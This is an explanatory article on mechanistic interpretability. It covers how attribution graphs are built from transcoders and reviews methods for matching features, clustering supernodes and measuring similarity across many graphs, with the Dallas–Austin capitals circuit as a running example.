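# Finding and clustering recurring subgraphs across collections of attribution graphs

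## Attribution graphs and the proposal to search many of them for patterns

An attribution graph is a map of the internal steps that led a language model to one output on one prompt. Most of its nodes are *features*, which are learned units that are active on few inputs and often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or the word "capital". Arrows between the nodes show how strongly each one raised or lowered the activity of another. Anthropic published the method in its present form in March 2025, and since May of that year anyone has been able to make these graphs for small open models in a web browser. Users made several thousand within months. A few researchers have since tried to search collections of graphs by computer for patterns that recur across prompts, hoping these point to general mechanisms of the model. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch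 of AI research that tries to describe what a neural network computes in terms people can understand, and it borrows some tools from biologists who study gene networks.

### How researchers build the graph

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It alternates between attention layers, which move information between token positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process the information at each position with artificial neurons. Both kinds of layer read from and add to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. Single neurons are poor units of explanation because they typically respond to many unrelated things. This is probably because a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons.

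Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) get around this in *Circuit Tracing* with a *transcoder*, a second network trained to imitate the MLP layers using features that are rarely active. In its simplest form, it takes an MLP layer's input *h* and computes feature activations *z* = *f*(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*h* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>), where *f* keeps the activations non-negative and training leaves nearly all of them at zero. It then estimates the layer's output as *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>. The full set of learned features is the *dictionary*. In a per-layer transcoder (PLT), each feature writes to the output of one layer only. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads at one layer and contributes to the MLP output there and at every later layer, which tends to give graphs with shorter paths.

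Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*, a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model. On prompts chosen to exclude easy cases, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's about half the time.

To study a given prompt, they therefore correct the copy so that it gives the same output as the original model on that prompt. They run the original, record its attention patterns (which positions read from which) and the divisors in its normalisation steps (which rescale the residual stream), and hold both fixed in the copy. At every layer and position, they also add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The result is called the *local replacement model*. Its frozen values and corrections are specific to the prompt, and it may not compute the output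 in the same way as the original.

Freezing makes the arithmetic simple. With attention and normalisation held constant, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* has the weight

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*<sub>*s*</sub> · *w*(*s*→*t*)

where *a*<sub>*s*</sub> is the activation of the source on this prompt and *w*(*s*→*t*) adds up all the routes from *s* to *t* that pass through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads without going through another feature. To take invented numbers: if a "Dallas" feature has activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 onto a "Texas" feature, the edge between them is 2, and if all the other edges into the "Texas" feature sum to 1, its total input is 3. Edges are thus *direct effects*. An influence that passes through an intermediate feature appears as a path of several edges.

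The finished graph has four kinds of node: input tokens, active features, output logits (the model's scores for candidate next tokens) and *error nodes*, which represent the part of a layer's output that the transcoder missed. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that leads back to one stops there. Because attention is frozen, the graph also shows what information moved between positions but not why. Ameisen and colleagues show how serious this omission can be with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" back to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which is active on the text of that option, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

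Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. *Pruning* removes the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output, counting their influence along all paths. The default settings cut nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold, but often leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

### The Dallas prompt

The best-known graph is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*. The paper applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might work this out in two steps, first identifying Texas and then its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

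The pruned graph contained several features for each idea, so the researchers grouped features with similar roles by hand and treated each group as one node, called a *supernode*. They gave the groups names such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say a capital", where "say" marks features that raise the score of particular output words. Whether features have similar roles depends on the prompt. For example, one feature in the "Texas" group responds to text about law and government in Texas, but the legal aspect is irrelevant to this prompt.

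The graph drawn this way has one route from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", and another from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin". It also has direct positive edges from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, so the model seems to use a shortcut as well as two-step reasoning.

All of that describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model by forcing groups of features to negative values. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model then named other state capitals. They rely most on changes in the model's answer, because the design of the intervention guarantees some of the agreement between features.

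They then drew the graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. It had the same arrangement of roles, with "California" in place of "Texas" and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and switched on the California features from the Oakland prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This comparison involved only two graphs, and the researchers saw the match by reading the labels.

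### Why one graph is not enough

A graph of the sum 57 + 39 shows how the model added those two numbers but does not directly show how it adds in general. Likewise, the graph for the Dallas prompt cannot show how the model stores facts about capitals in general. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their examples and call them existence proofs. The method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter.

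Time also limits how many graphs a person can read. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained reader can spot a graph's key mechanisms in under ten minutes but needs one to two hours to understand the overall picture, not counting follow-up experiments. At one to two hours each, a thousand graphs would take one person about six months to a year of full-time work.

An obvious way to avoid prompts altogether is to read the connections off the transcoder's weights, which are the same for every input. Ameisen and colleagues tried this and found interference. Millions of features share one residual stream, so nearly all of them have some weight onto one another, and many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together, so those weights have no effect. They got more readable results by weighting each connection by how strongly its two features are active together over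 a large body of text. They note that one version of this resembles averaging many attribution graphs. However, the correction relies heavily on the co-activation statistics and works poorly for features that suppress each other.

A narrow domain worked better. Ameisen and colleagues ran 10,000 addition prompts, covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and kept the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the connections among these features made arithmetical sense. For instance, features that promote a number ending in 5 received input from features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". Pooling the prompts revealed a more general structure than any single graph contained. But addition is unusually easy to study, because a researcher can plot what each feature does over every possible input.

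### Where the proposal came from

Lindsey and colleagues followed their case studies with a list of structures they found repeatedly. One is convergent paths and shortcuts, where a source node influences a target by several routes of different lengths. For example, "Texas" features often raise the score of "Austin" both directly and through "say Austin" features. The researchers identified this structure with the *coherent feedforward loop*, a pattern the biologist Uri Alon catalogued in living systems, in which A influences C both directly and through B, and both routes push in the same direction. Other structures on the list depend on what the nodes mean. In a "default" circuit, features for the Assistant role switch on "can't answer the question" features, and features for familiar names switch those off.

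These were impressions from graphs the researchers had chosen to study. The researchers did not count the patterns or estimate how often they would appear anyway. This matters a lot for the feedforward loop because attribution graphs have no directed cycles, so any three nodes that are all connected to one another must form a feedforward loop (coherent or not), whatever the model is doing.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (29 May 2025) announced the release of a free software library for generating attribution graphs and an interface on Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting the features of language models. The first models supported were Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library, which handles models of up to 14 billion parameters and returns the full table of direct effects for a prompt.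 Most studies in this field take their graphs from this library or Neuronpedia, so the evidence comes largely from small models and, in the case of Neuronpedia, from prompts that users happened to find interesting.

In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind published *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a review of attempts to replicate and extend the method. By then users had made over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. The Dallas result had held up on Gemma-2-2B, a much weaker model than Haiku, with both the "Texas" step and the shortcut present. The review describes single graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms, and observes that discoveries about algorithms tend to come from studying many related prompts together. It explicitly suggests that future work could automate this by merging graphs.

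In one of the review's own cases, Goodfire studied how GPT-2, an early and small OpenAI model, continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Many of the features behind this behavior responded only to a narrow range of years, so the graph for 1711 gave a partial view, and the researchers noted that a family of graphs over many years might give a fuller one. The review lists as open questions whether the analysis of a graph (grouping supernodes, finding the main pathways, checking them by experiment) could become systematic or even automatic, and whether merging graphs could give a more global picture of the circuit.

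Automatic grouping has advanced furthest. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use a language model, GPT-5 mini, to describe each feature and sort the descriptions into named supernodes. The model bases each description on five example texts and the output words the feature most promotes and suppresses. Annotating a heavily pruned graph costs about five cents, and a denser one with about 585 features costs about sixty. The procedure was tested on 100 questions of the Dallas type, half with a US state as the intermediate place and half with a country. It found a supernode for the intermediate place in 97 of them. Two of the three failures were oversights, and in the third the pruned graph contained no feature for the intermediate place.

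Patel and colleagues then annotated 1,000 graphs made from Wikipedia sentences. Another language model rated how interesting the graphs were, and the researchers used the ratings to choose ten to read, of which they reported two. In one, features about rivers were active as the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the sentence had not mentioned water. Reading graphs now takes much less effort, but the procedure ignores a graph's edges when it groups features. It also annotates each graph separately, so comparing the annotations across graphs would be a further step.

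### Motifs and clusters

The simplest recurring pattern is a single feature. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports on graphs built around a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one concept, such as toxicity, from the model's activations. Over 100 prompts per concept, the features that best predicted the probe's reading appeared 6 to 21 times more often than a random feature, while the outer parts of the graphs varied from prompt to prompt. That baseline is easy to beat because any given feature is active on few inputs, but the result suggests that graphs for related prompts can share a core.

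A *motif* is larger: a subgraph that recurs more often than some stated comparison would lead one to expect. An *unlabelled motif* consists of a pattern of edges and nothing else, so a feedforward loop counts whether its nodes concern Texas or punctuation. This makes the search easy to run across prompts and even across models, because nobody has to decide which feature in one graph corresponds to which in another. *applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution*, a post that takes up both of the August review's questions, searches 99 Neuronpedia graphs in this way. (The forum LessWrong rejected it automatically under a rule against text written with heavy use of language models.)

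A *labelled motif* also fixes the identity or role of each node. For example, the Dallas and Oakland graphs both contain "city, then state, then say the capital". Labelled motifs are closer to what most people would call a mechanism, but they depend on labels that match between graphs, and features are often too specific to match. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. For the same reason, Lindsey and colleagues regard the generalisation they can detect across prompts as a lower bound on the true amount.

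Clustering also comes in two forms. Clustering *nodes* sorts features into supernodes, as Patel and colleagues do within one graph. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) clusters nodes over a whole set of prompts, grouping units that respond to similar input tokens and have similar effects on the output. It recovers the steps of the Dallas circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, using the model's own neurons as units, with no transcoder. Clustering *whole graphs* groups prompts whose graphs use similar components and connections. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces one circuit per prompt and sorts the circuits into families, though its nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, which are much coarser units than features.

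A pattern found by any of these searches may reflect a general mechanism that the model applies to many inputs, or it may be an artifact of the tools. Artifacts could arise if the transcoder breaks one smooth computation into many similar pieces, or if pruning tends to keep certain shapes. The August review gives an example that it leaves unresolved. To find a rhyme for "bent", models appear to use features that promote words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", alongside a dedicated rhyme feature. The model may combine several rough rules, or the transcoder may have split a single rule into fragments.

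## Deciding when nodes in different graphs count as the same

To count how often a pattern occurs across a set of graphs, a researcher first needs a rule for deciding when a node in one graph corresponds to a node in another. Only searches for unlabelled motifs can do without one. A strict rule finds few matches and misses resemblances that a person would see at once, such as the one between the Dallas and Oakland graphs, while a loose enough rule matches almost any two graphs.

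### Matching single features

Every feature in a dictionary has an index number, and a feature node in an attribution graph is one feature at one token position. The strictest rule counts two nodes as the same only if both the index and the position match. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, apply this rule in about the most favourable setting possible. They edit a single fact in Gemma-2-2B, for example moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and compare the graphs for the same prompt before and after the edit. Every position lines up because the prompt doesn't change, and each index refers to the same feature in both graphs because they use one transcoder for both.

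Even so, across 500 such edits, about 94% of the nodes in the graph made after the edit counted as new. Most of these changes were small. Friedman and Song measured how much activations moved on prompts about other subjects, whose facts the edit should not have changed, and took the 99th percentile of those movements as a noise floor. Only 14% of the nodes moved up by more than that. The transcoder was also trained on data from the unedited model, so it fit the edited model less well, and some of the new nodes may come from that poor fit. Matching nodes one by one therefore requires knowing how much two graphs differ when nothing relevant has changed.

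The position requirement is mostly a hindrance when the prompts differ. The capitals prompts of Patel and colleagues include "The capital of the state containing Birmingham is" and the same sentence with "the Grand Canyon" in place of "Birmingham". The final "is", where the model produces its answer, comes later in the second sentence, so none of the nodes there can match. The rule suits sets of prompts that share a template and have the same number of tokens. It keeps a feature's different uses separate, since the same feature can have quite different edges at "Dallas" and at the final "is".

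A natural next step is to ignore position and merge all nodes with the same index. This takes little compute, needs no labels and works for prompts of different lengths. Friedman and Song use this rule in a tool that pools a feature's scores over several wordings of one fact, but they release the tool without evaluating it.

How much it recovers depends on the prompts. A 2026 revision of *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) measures feature overlap between graphs for prompts that ask for the capital of the state containing a city, the author of a book, the founder of a company or the first name of a painter. Birardi compared the sets of features in the graphs for 1,592 pairs of entities from the same domain, such as two US states. The mean Jaccard similarity was 0.47 for states, 0.36 for products, 0.31 for books and 0.29 for paintings, all well above chance.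 For sets of equal size, a Jaccard similarity of 0.47 means that each shares a little under two thirds of its features with the other.

Much of this overlap is near the input. For pairs of states, the similarity was 0.54 in the early layers and 0.29 in the late ones, and for products it fell from 0.50 to 0.16. Prompts within a domain share a template, and words like "capital" and "state" will activate the same features however the model later uses them. Birardi reports that the features that keep their role across graphs are usually structural, such as those for prepositions and forms of "to be". Matching by index thus tends to recover the template and loses much of the later computation, where the model arrives at "Austin" in one case and "Sacramento" in the other.

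The rule also makes both kinds of mistake. It misses matches when one concept has several index numbers. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) note in *CLT-Forge* that similar features often emerge at several layers, which gives a graph duplicate nodes for one concept. Cross-layer transcoders reduce this duplication. Dictionaries can also split a concept into fragments or change from one training run to the next, and index numbers can't be compared across dictionaries.

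False matches arise when one feature has different roles in different graphs. Birardi took features that appeared in the graphs of two entities and checked whether they were in the same supernode in both. For states, 77% were in the same supernode, 16% were in corresponding ones, such as "Say (Austin)" and "Say (Sacramento)", and 7% were in unrelated ones. For books, 40% were in unrelated supernodes, which Birardi attributes largely to the difficulty of matching literary names by keyword. If that is right, the 40% reflects labeling errors more than features changing roles.

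### Matching groups and roles

Matching by supernode avoids the problem of duplicates because two nodes count as the same if they belong to the same group, even if one graph contains a feature and the other a near-copy of it. But the groups have to be formed first, and any mistakes in them carry over into every later count. The search also leaves out nodes that fit no group. In the capitals graphs of Patel and colleagues, the language model placed an average of 27 out of 45 features in groups. Birardi grouped 458 of the 1,182 features in a Dallas graph into eight supernodes.

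Matching also depends on whether the researcher groups features over all the prompts at once or graph by graph. Grouping over all the prompts gives each supernode a fixed membership, so matching is automatic. If features are grouped graph by graph, the supernodes of different graphs have to be matched by name. Patel and colleagues did this on a small scale to score their capitals test, searching the supernode labels for the name of the right state or country. Plain text matching missed "Portuguese" when looking for "Portugal" and wrongly accepted "University" as a match for "University of Budapest", so they corrected such cases by hand. Manual correction is manageable with 100 graphs and one known name for each, but it would be much harder in an open-ended search, where nobody knows which names to look for.

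The loosest rule matches nodes by role, so "Texas" on the Dallas prompt corresponds to "California" on the Oakland prompt. Only this kind of rule lets the two graphs count as instances of one pattern. But role matching is less specific. With only four roles, a chain of three nodes can be labelled in just 64 ways, so some labellings will recur in any large collection of graphs. Giving two nodes the same role also assumes that the model treats them alike, which needs a separate test.

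### ADAG: grouping units by their inputs and effects

Arora and colleagues' system, ADAG, groups neurons without using labels. Its procedure would also work with transcoder features. The researchers first trace a graph for each prompt, starting from the five most likely next tokens. They keep the neurons whose contribution to those tokens' logits exceeds 0.5% of the total.

For each neuron *f* on a prompt *x*, they then compute two lists of numbers, which together make up its *attribution profile*. The *input attribution* has one entry for each input token *i*:

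Attr(*f*, *x*)<sub>*i*</sub> = *x*<sub>*i*</sub> · ∂*f*/∂*x*<sub>*i*</sub>

where *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the vector that represents the token. This estimates how much of the neuron's activation came from that token. The *output contribution* has one entry for each candidate next token *j*:

Contrib(*f*, *x*)<sub>*j*</sub> = *f*(*x*) · ∂*y*<sub>*j*</sub>/∂*f*

where *f*(*x*) is the neuron's activation and *y*<sub>*j*</sub> is the candidate's logit. This estimates how much the neuron raised or lowered that candidate's score. A neuron that responds to "Dallas" and promotes "Austin" would have a large entry for "Dallas" in the first list and for "Austin" in the second. As in other attribution graphs, the researchers freeze the nonlinear parts of the model when they take these derivatives.

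Researchers more often judge a neuron by the texts that activate it most and the output words it directly promotes. Arora and colleagues argue that this puts too much weight on the token where the neuron fires. They sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers. In later layers, much of the relevant input came from further back.

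To compare two neurons on one prompt, they take the cosine similarity of the two input attributions and call it *a*, and do the same for the output contributions to get *b*. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. They set any negative value to zero and combine the two with a harmonic mean:

*s* = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

The score is a harmonic mean, so it is low unless both similarities are high, and zero if either is zero. With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.5. If two neurons both respond to "Dallas" but have opposite effects on the output, with one raising "Austin" and the other lowering it, they score zero however similar their inputs are.

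The overall similarity of neurons *i* and *j* is then the average of *s* over *C*<sub>*ij*</sub>, the set of prompts whose graphs contain both of them:

*S*<sub>*ij*</sub> = (1/|*C*<sub>*ij*</sub>|) Σ<sub>*c* ∈ *C*<sub>*ij*</sub></sub> *s*<sub>*c*</sub>(*i*, *j*)

If two neurons never appear on the same prompt, *S*<sub>*ij*</sub> is zero, even if their functions are equivalent. For example, a neuron that appears only on prompts about Texas has zero similarity to one that appears only on prompts about California. ADAG can therefore recognise the same group on many prompts, but it has no direct way to discover that two different groups have the same role. This is consistent with the clusters it produced, in which "Dallas Texas", "Los Angeles California" and "Louisville Frankfort" are all separate. The average also makes no allowance for small samples, so a pair that shares a single prompt can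 score as high as a pair that shares fifty.

The last step is spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as the weights of a network and looks for groups with strong internal connections. It uses the normalised Laplacian *L* = *I* − *D*<sup>−1/2</sup>*SD*<sup>−1/2</sup>, where *D* is a diagonal matrix of the row sums of *S*. The *k* eigenvectors of *L* with the smallest eigenvalues give each neuron a set of coordinates, which k-means uses to divide the neurons into *k* clusters. The researchers choose *k* by hand.

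Arora and colleagues compared nine versions of the procedure on prompts about state capitals, with 16 and with 64 clusters, using three measures. *Balance* is the variation in cluster size divided by the mean size, so lower values mean more even sizes. The *silhouette* runs from −1 to 1 and compares a neuron's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster. *Opposing signs* is the share of pairs within a cluster whose output contributions all have opposite signs.

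| Version | Balance (16 / 64) | Silhouette (16 / 64) | Opposing signs (16 / 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised, harmonic mean (chosen) | 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.07 / 0.19 | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| Normalised, mean with negatives set to zero | 0.25 / 0.40 | −0.10 / 0.14 | 1.3% / 0.5% |
| Normalised, mean rescaled to 0–1 | 0.47 / 0.54 | 0.09 / 0.04 | 0.2% / 1.5% |
| Unnormalised, harmonic mean | 1.91 / 3.05 | 0.09 / 0.20 | 1.3% / 11.7% |
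| Unnormalised, mean with negatives set to zero | 1.79 / 2.04 | 0.09 / 0.27 | 0.5% / 5.2% |
| Unnormalised, mean rescaled to 0–1 | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.07 / 0.16 | 0.1% / 2.0% |
| K-means on the joined profiles | 2.97 / 4.16 | −0.06 / 0.02 | 14.4% / 10.3% |
| Ward clustering on the joined profiles | 3.28 / 5.18 | −0.08 / −0.05 | 14.6% / 12.4% |
| Spectral clustering on the joined profiles | 3.81 / 7.12 | −0.17 / −0.18 | 20.2% / 22.5% |

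The chosen version clearly beats the three simple baselines at the bottom, but silhouettes of 0.07 and 0.19 indicate weak separation. At 0.19, a neuron is roughly 19% closer to its own cluster than to the next one, so many neurons would fit about as well in another cluster. The highest silhouette from any version was 0.27, and that version had much less even clusters. The researchers wanted even clusters for convenience, and the model's real groups, if it has any, may be very uneven. The low rate of opposing signs is partly a result of the formula, which gives such pairs a score of zero.

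Ablation gives better evidence. Arora and colleagues grouped the neurons into 64 clusters and set one cluster at a time to zero on the Dallas prompt. The model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on this prompt, and for 22 of the 25 clusters they list, it stayed between 94% and 99%. Ablating a cluster labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas", at 93.4%. Ablating "Dallas Texas" cut "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Ablating "not[southern capitals]", a cluster that suppresses those answers, raised "Austin" to 98.4%. These effects agree with the labels and with an earlier manual analysis of the same circuit.

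The appendix gives the same ablations for prompts about California and Georgia, which are more informative about matching. Removing the "capital city first token" cluster made the model answer "California" (87.1%) on the California prompt and "Georgia" (96.5%) on the Georgia prompt, although on the latter it already preferred "Georgia" to the correct "Atlanta" before the ablation. The same cluster thus has a similar effect on three prompts, which is about as strong as the evidence for a match gets in this field.

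The clusters specific to each state are less alike. Removing "Los Angeles California" left "Sacramento" at 89.1%, while most other ablations left it at 93% or 94%. Removing "Georgia Savannah" reduced "Atlanta" from around a third to 5.5%. All three clusters would fill the "city and state" slot in a labelled motif, but their importance differs greatly. Perhaps the model handles California differently, or the clustering gathered a smaller share of the neurons that matter for that state.

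Arora and colleagues also used ADAG to find clusters that, when suppressed or amplified, changed how often Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful medical advice.

### Probe prompting: grouping features by how they respond

Birardi groups features by testing them on new prompts. A language model reads the original prompt and proposes concepts, such as "Texas" or "capital". It then writes a short *probe prompt* for each concept, for example "The capital city of Delaware is Dover". The program records each feature's activation on every probe, including the token where it peaks and how widely it spreads.

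Fixed rules use these records to assign each feature one of four roles. A feature that peaks on the same word in at least 80% of the probes is a detector for that word. A feature that responds to several related words is a concept detector. For example, one feature in a painting graph was active on "Edward", "Hopper" and the pieces of "Nighthawks". A feature with diffuse activity across a sentence is a relationship feature. A feature in layer 7 or later that peaks mainly on function words such as "is" counts as a "Say X" feature. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

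In the original version, Birardi tried this on five prompts, covering two state capitals, Michael Jordan's sport, an antonym and the diaphragm. The reduced graphs scored lower than the full graphs on two standard measures. *Completeness*, the share of the influence entering the nodes that comes from retained features and tokens, averaged 0.83, compared with 0.90 for the full graphs. *Replacement*, the share of the influence running from input to output that passes through retained features, averaged 0.54, compared with 0.70. But these scores depend on which features the method keeps, and Birardi points out that they hardly change if the same features are grouped differently, so they are not evidence for the grouping.

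For that, Birardi compared the supernodes with clusters based on cosine similarity, using the Michael Jordan prompt. Features in a supernode peaked on the same token more consistently (0.43 against 0.18) and had more similar activation patterns (0.76 against 0.13). This is also weak evidence, because it comes from one prompt and the rules already sort features by where they peak and how their activity spreads.

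The 2026 revision adds a causal test. Birardi suppressed the supernodes of one entity, amplified those of another and checked whether the model switched to the second entity's answer. Over 2,450 pairs of US states, the model switched 43% of the time when Birardi tuned the strength for each pair, and 73% when Birardi also chose the best of seven combinations of supernodes. Intervening on features picked only for their high influence caused the switch 4% of the time, and on random features less than 5%, so the supernodes do carry information about the answer.

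For the Dallas prompt, Birardi compared the 458 automatically grouped features with 22 that people had picked by hand for a public graph. He tried to use each set to switch the model's answer to "Austin" for each of the other 49 states. The automatic set worked for 40 states and the hand-picked one for 38. Because the two sets did almost equally well despite differing about twentyfold in size, the experiment can't determine which nodes belong to the circuit.

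The four roles are also a simplification. Birardi ran standard clustering algorithms on the measurements for about 8,000 features and found that 8 to 13 groups fit best. With four groups, k-means agreed with the rules only moderately, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For paintings alone, the index was 0.24. Changing the thresholds by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features, so the rules are stable, but a finer set of roles would fit the data better. A motif search using these four roles would sometimes count different kinds of feature as the same.

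### Grouping features by their descriptions

The pipeline of Patel and colleagues, presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, is the simplest of the three. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature, then groups the features in three passes. The first pass sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, the second assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, and the third merges, renames or drops groups. At every stage, GPT-5 mini also receives the original prompt and the analyzed model's three most likely next tokens.

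The pipeline found supernodes for the intermediate state or country on 97 of 100 capitals prompts. Patel and colleagues checked these supernodes by intervening on the model. Suppressing them lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their activity raised it, including on prompts the model had got wrong.

They also compared the automatic groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs. A language model received a group's description and ten feature descriptions, and had to pick the one feature that belonged to the group. It succeeded 93% of the time for groups from the full automatic pipeline, 67% for human groups and 22% for random ones. This test favors the pipeline, which groups features by similar descriptions, whereas a person may group features that look different but do the same job on a particular prompt. On a second test, which used texts that activate the features, the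 automatic and human groups scored about the same (83% and 82%).

### What each method could invent

When researchers choose labels in advance, they tend to find the pattern they expected. The risk is greatest for Patel and colleagues, because they give GPT-5 mini the question and the predicted answer, and its training data presumably included the fact that Dallas is in Texas. They also instruct it to drop groups with no clear connection to the prompt's "reasoning chain" and to keep intermediate steps. That makes a neat sequence of city, state and capital more likely, whatever else is in the graph.

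The instructions also require group names to come from the feature descriptions, and there is some evidence that GPT-5 mini complies. When Patel and colleagues ran the pipeline on raw neurons instead of transcoder features, the graph for Burlington had no "Vermont" group, although GPT-5 mini could easily have supplied one. The steering results also suggest that most of the groups are real. Still, the word "Dallas" may activate features about Texas whether or not the model being studied needs the state to answer. A useful control would be to annotate prompts that mention Dallas but ask about something else, and count how often a "Texas" group appears.

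With probe prompting, the language model proposes the concepts before anyone measures how features respond to them, so a concept it fails to propose is unlikely to become a supernode. The naming rule can also give the same feature different names on different probes. When a feature peaks on a function word such as "is", Birardi names it after the nearest content word within seven tokens. A feature that promotes capitals in general could therefore become "Say (Austin)" on the Dallas probes and "Say (Sacramento)" on the Oakland ones, and 15 features did change names in this way. Someone comparing the labels would mistake this one general feature for two specialised outputs with matching roles.

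ADAG is less exposed to this, since Arora and colleagues group neurons before a language model names the groups. But spectral clustering returns 64 clusters when set to 64, whether or not the model has that many distinct groups. The clusters also depend on the choice of prompts. If the answer to every prompt is a state capital, neurons that would behave differently on other questions may look identical. The names also vary too much to use for matching. In one appendix table, cluster 13 is "Oklahoma Tulsa" and cluster 8 is "not[factual city answers]", but in another they are "Ohio Oklahoma" and "not[Phoenix Arizona]".

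Supernodes can score well on interpretability even when their labels rarely name a mechanism, as Patel and colleagues show with about 200 addition problems. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers by two parallel routes, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the answer. Of the pipeline's 1,885 supernodes for Gemma-2-2B, only 12 had names that referred to any arithmetic mechanism. Most were named after digits or other symbols in the prompt, and most of the rest after producing a number. Yet the supernodes scored 87% on the test of picking out a member feature, where chance is 10%. Gemma may not add in the same way as Haiku, but Patel and colleagues blame the labels, which they consider too coarse to reveal the structure. The pipeline does well when the intermediate step has an everyday name like "Texas", but a search based on its labels would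 probably miss mechanisms whose steps have no such name.

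## Grouping whole graphs by similarity

Given a rule for matching nodes, a researcher can measure how similar two whole graphs are and group prompts with similar graphs. Merging graphs depends on this grouping, because it only makes sense to merge them if the prompts share a mechanism. In an early example, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues clustered passages of ordinary text by what happened inside a small model as it predicted the next token, then traced one circuit per cluster. Two studies from 2026 instead group prompts by the components and connections the model uses for each prompt.

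### Measuring how alike two graphs are

The Dallas and Oakland graphs are a good test case. Leaving out the shortcut from city to answer, each has four edges between supernodes:

- Dallas: "Dallas" → "Texas"; "Texas" → "say Austin"; "capital" → "say a capital"; "say a capital" → "say Austin"
- Oakland: "Oakland" → "California"; "California" → "say Sacramento"; "capital" → "say a capital"; "say a capital" → "say Sacramento"

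*Jaccard similarity* is the simplest measure. The two graphs share one edge, "capital" → "say a capital", out of seven distinct edges, so their Jaccard similarity is 1/7, or about 0.14. They share two of eight distinct nodes, so their node similarity is 0.25. If the researcher relabels the nodes by role, so that "Dallas" and "Oakland" both become "city", the graphs share all four edges and their edge similarity is 1.

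Jaccard similarity ignores edge weights. An edge that was almost pruned counts as much as the strongest one, and an edge that is positive in one graph matches the same edge if it is negative in another. It also penalises differences in size, so a graph of 100 edges contained in a graph of 400 scores only 0.25. But it is very fast to compute. A collection of 3,000 graphs requires about 4.5 million pairwise comparisons, which an ordinary computer can handle.

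*Cosine similarity* takes the weights into account. Each distinct edge gets a place in a list, which holds the edge's weight in that graph, or zero if the graph lacks the edge. For two such lists *w* and *w*′, the similarity is

cos(*w*, *w*′) = Σ<sub>*e*</sub> *w*<sub>*e*</sub>*w*′<sub>*e*</sub> / (‖*w*‖ ‖*w*′‖)

Under cosine similarity, the Dallas and Oakland graphs score 1/4 if all the weights are equal. They score 0.75 if the shared edge has weight 3 and the others weight 1, and 0.04 if the shared edge has weight 1 and the others weight 3. A few strong edges can therefore determine the score. Relabelling by role also no longer guarantees a score of 1. If the route through the state has weights of 3 in one graph and 1 in the other, and the route through "say a capital" has the reverse, the score is 0.6 even though the edges are the same. Cosine similarity ignores overall scale and takes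 about as much computation as Jaccard.

*Graph edit distance* is the smallest number of changes that turns one graph into another, where a change adds, removes or relabels a node or an edge. Turning the Dallas graph into the Oakland graph takes three relabellings. The distance reflects their shared arrangement even before anyone assigns roles, but in its basic form, replacing "Texas" with "California" counts the same as replacing it with "comma". Finding the smallest set of changes is also NP-hard, and exact programs generally become impractical beyond a few dozen nodes. If relabelling is forbidden and every node has a fixed identity, no search is needed, but the distance just counts the nodes and edges that only one graph has, which is close to what Jaccard uses.

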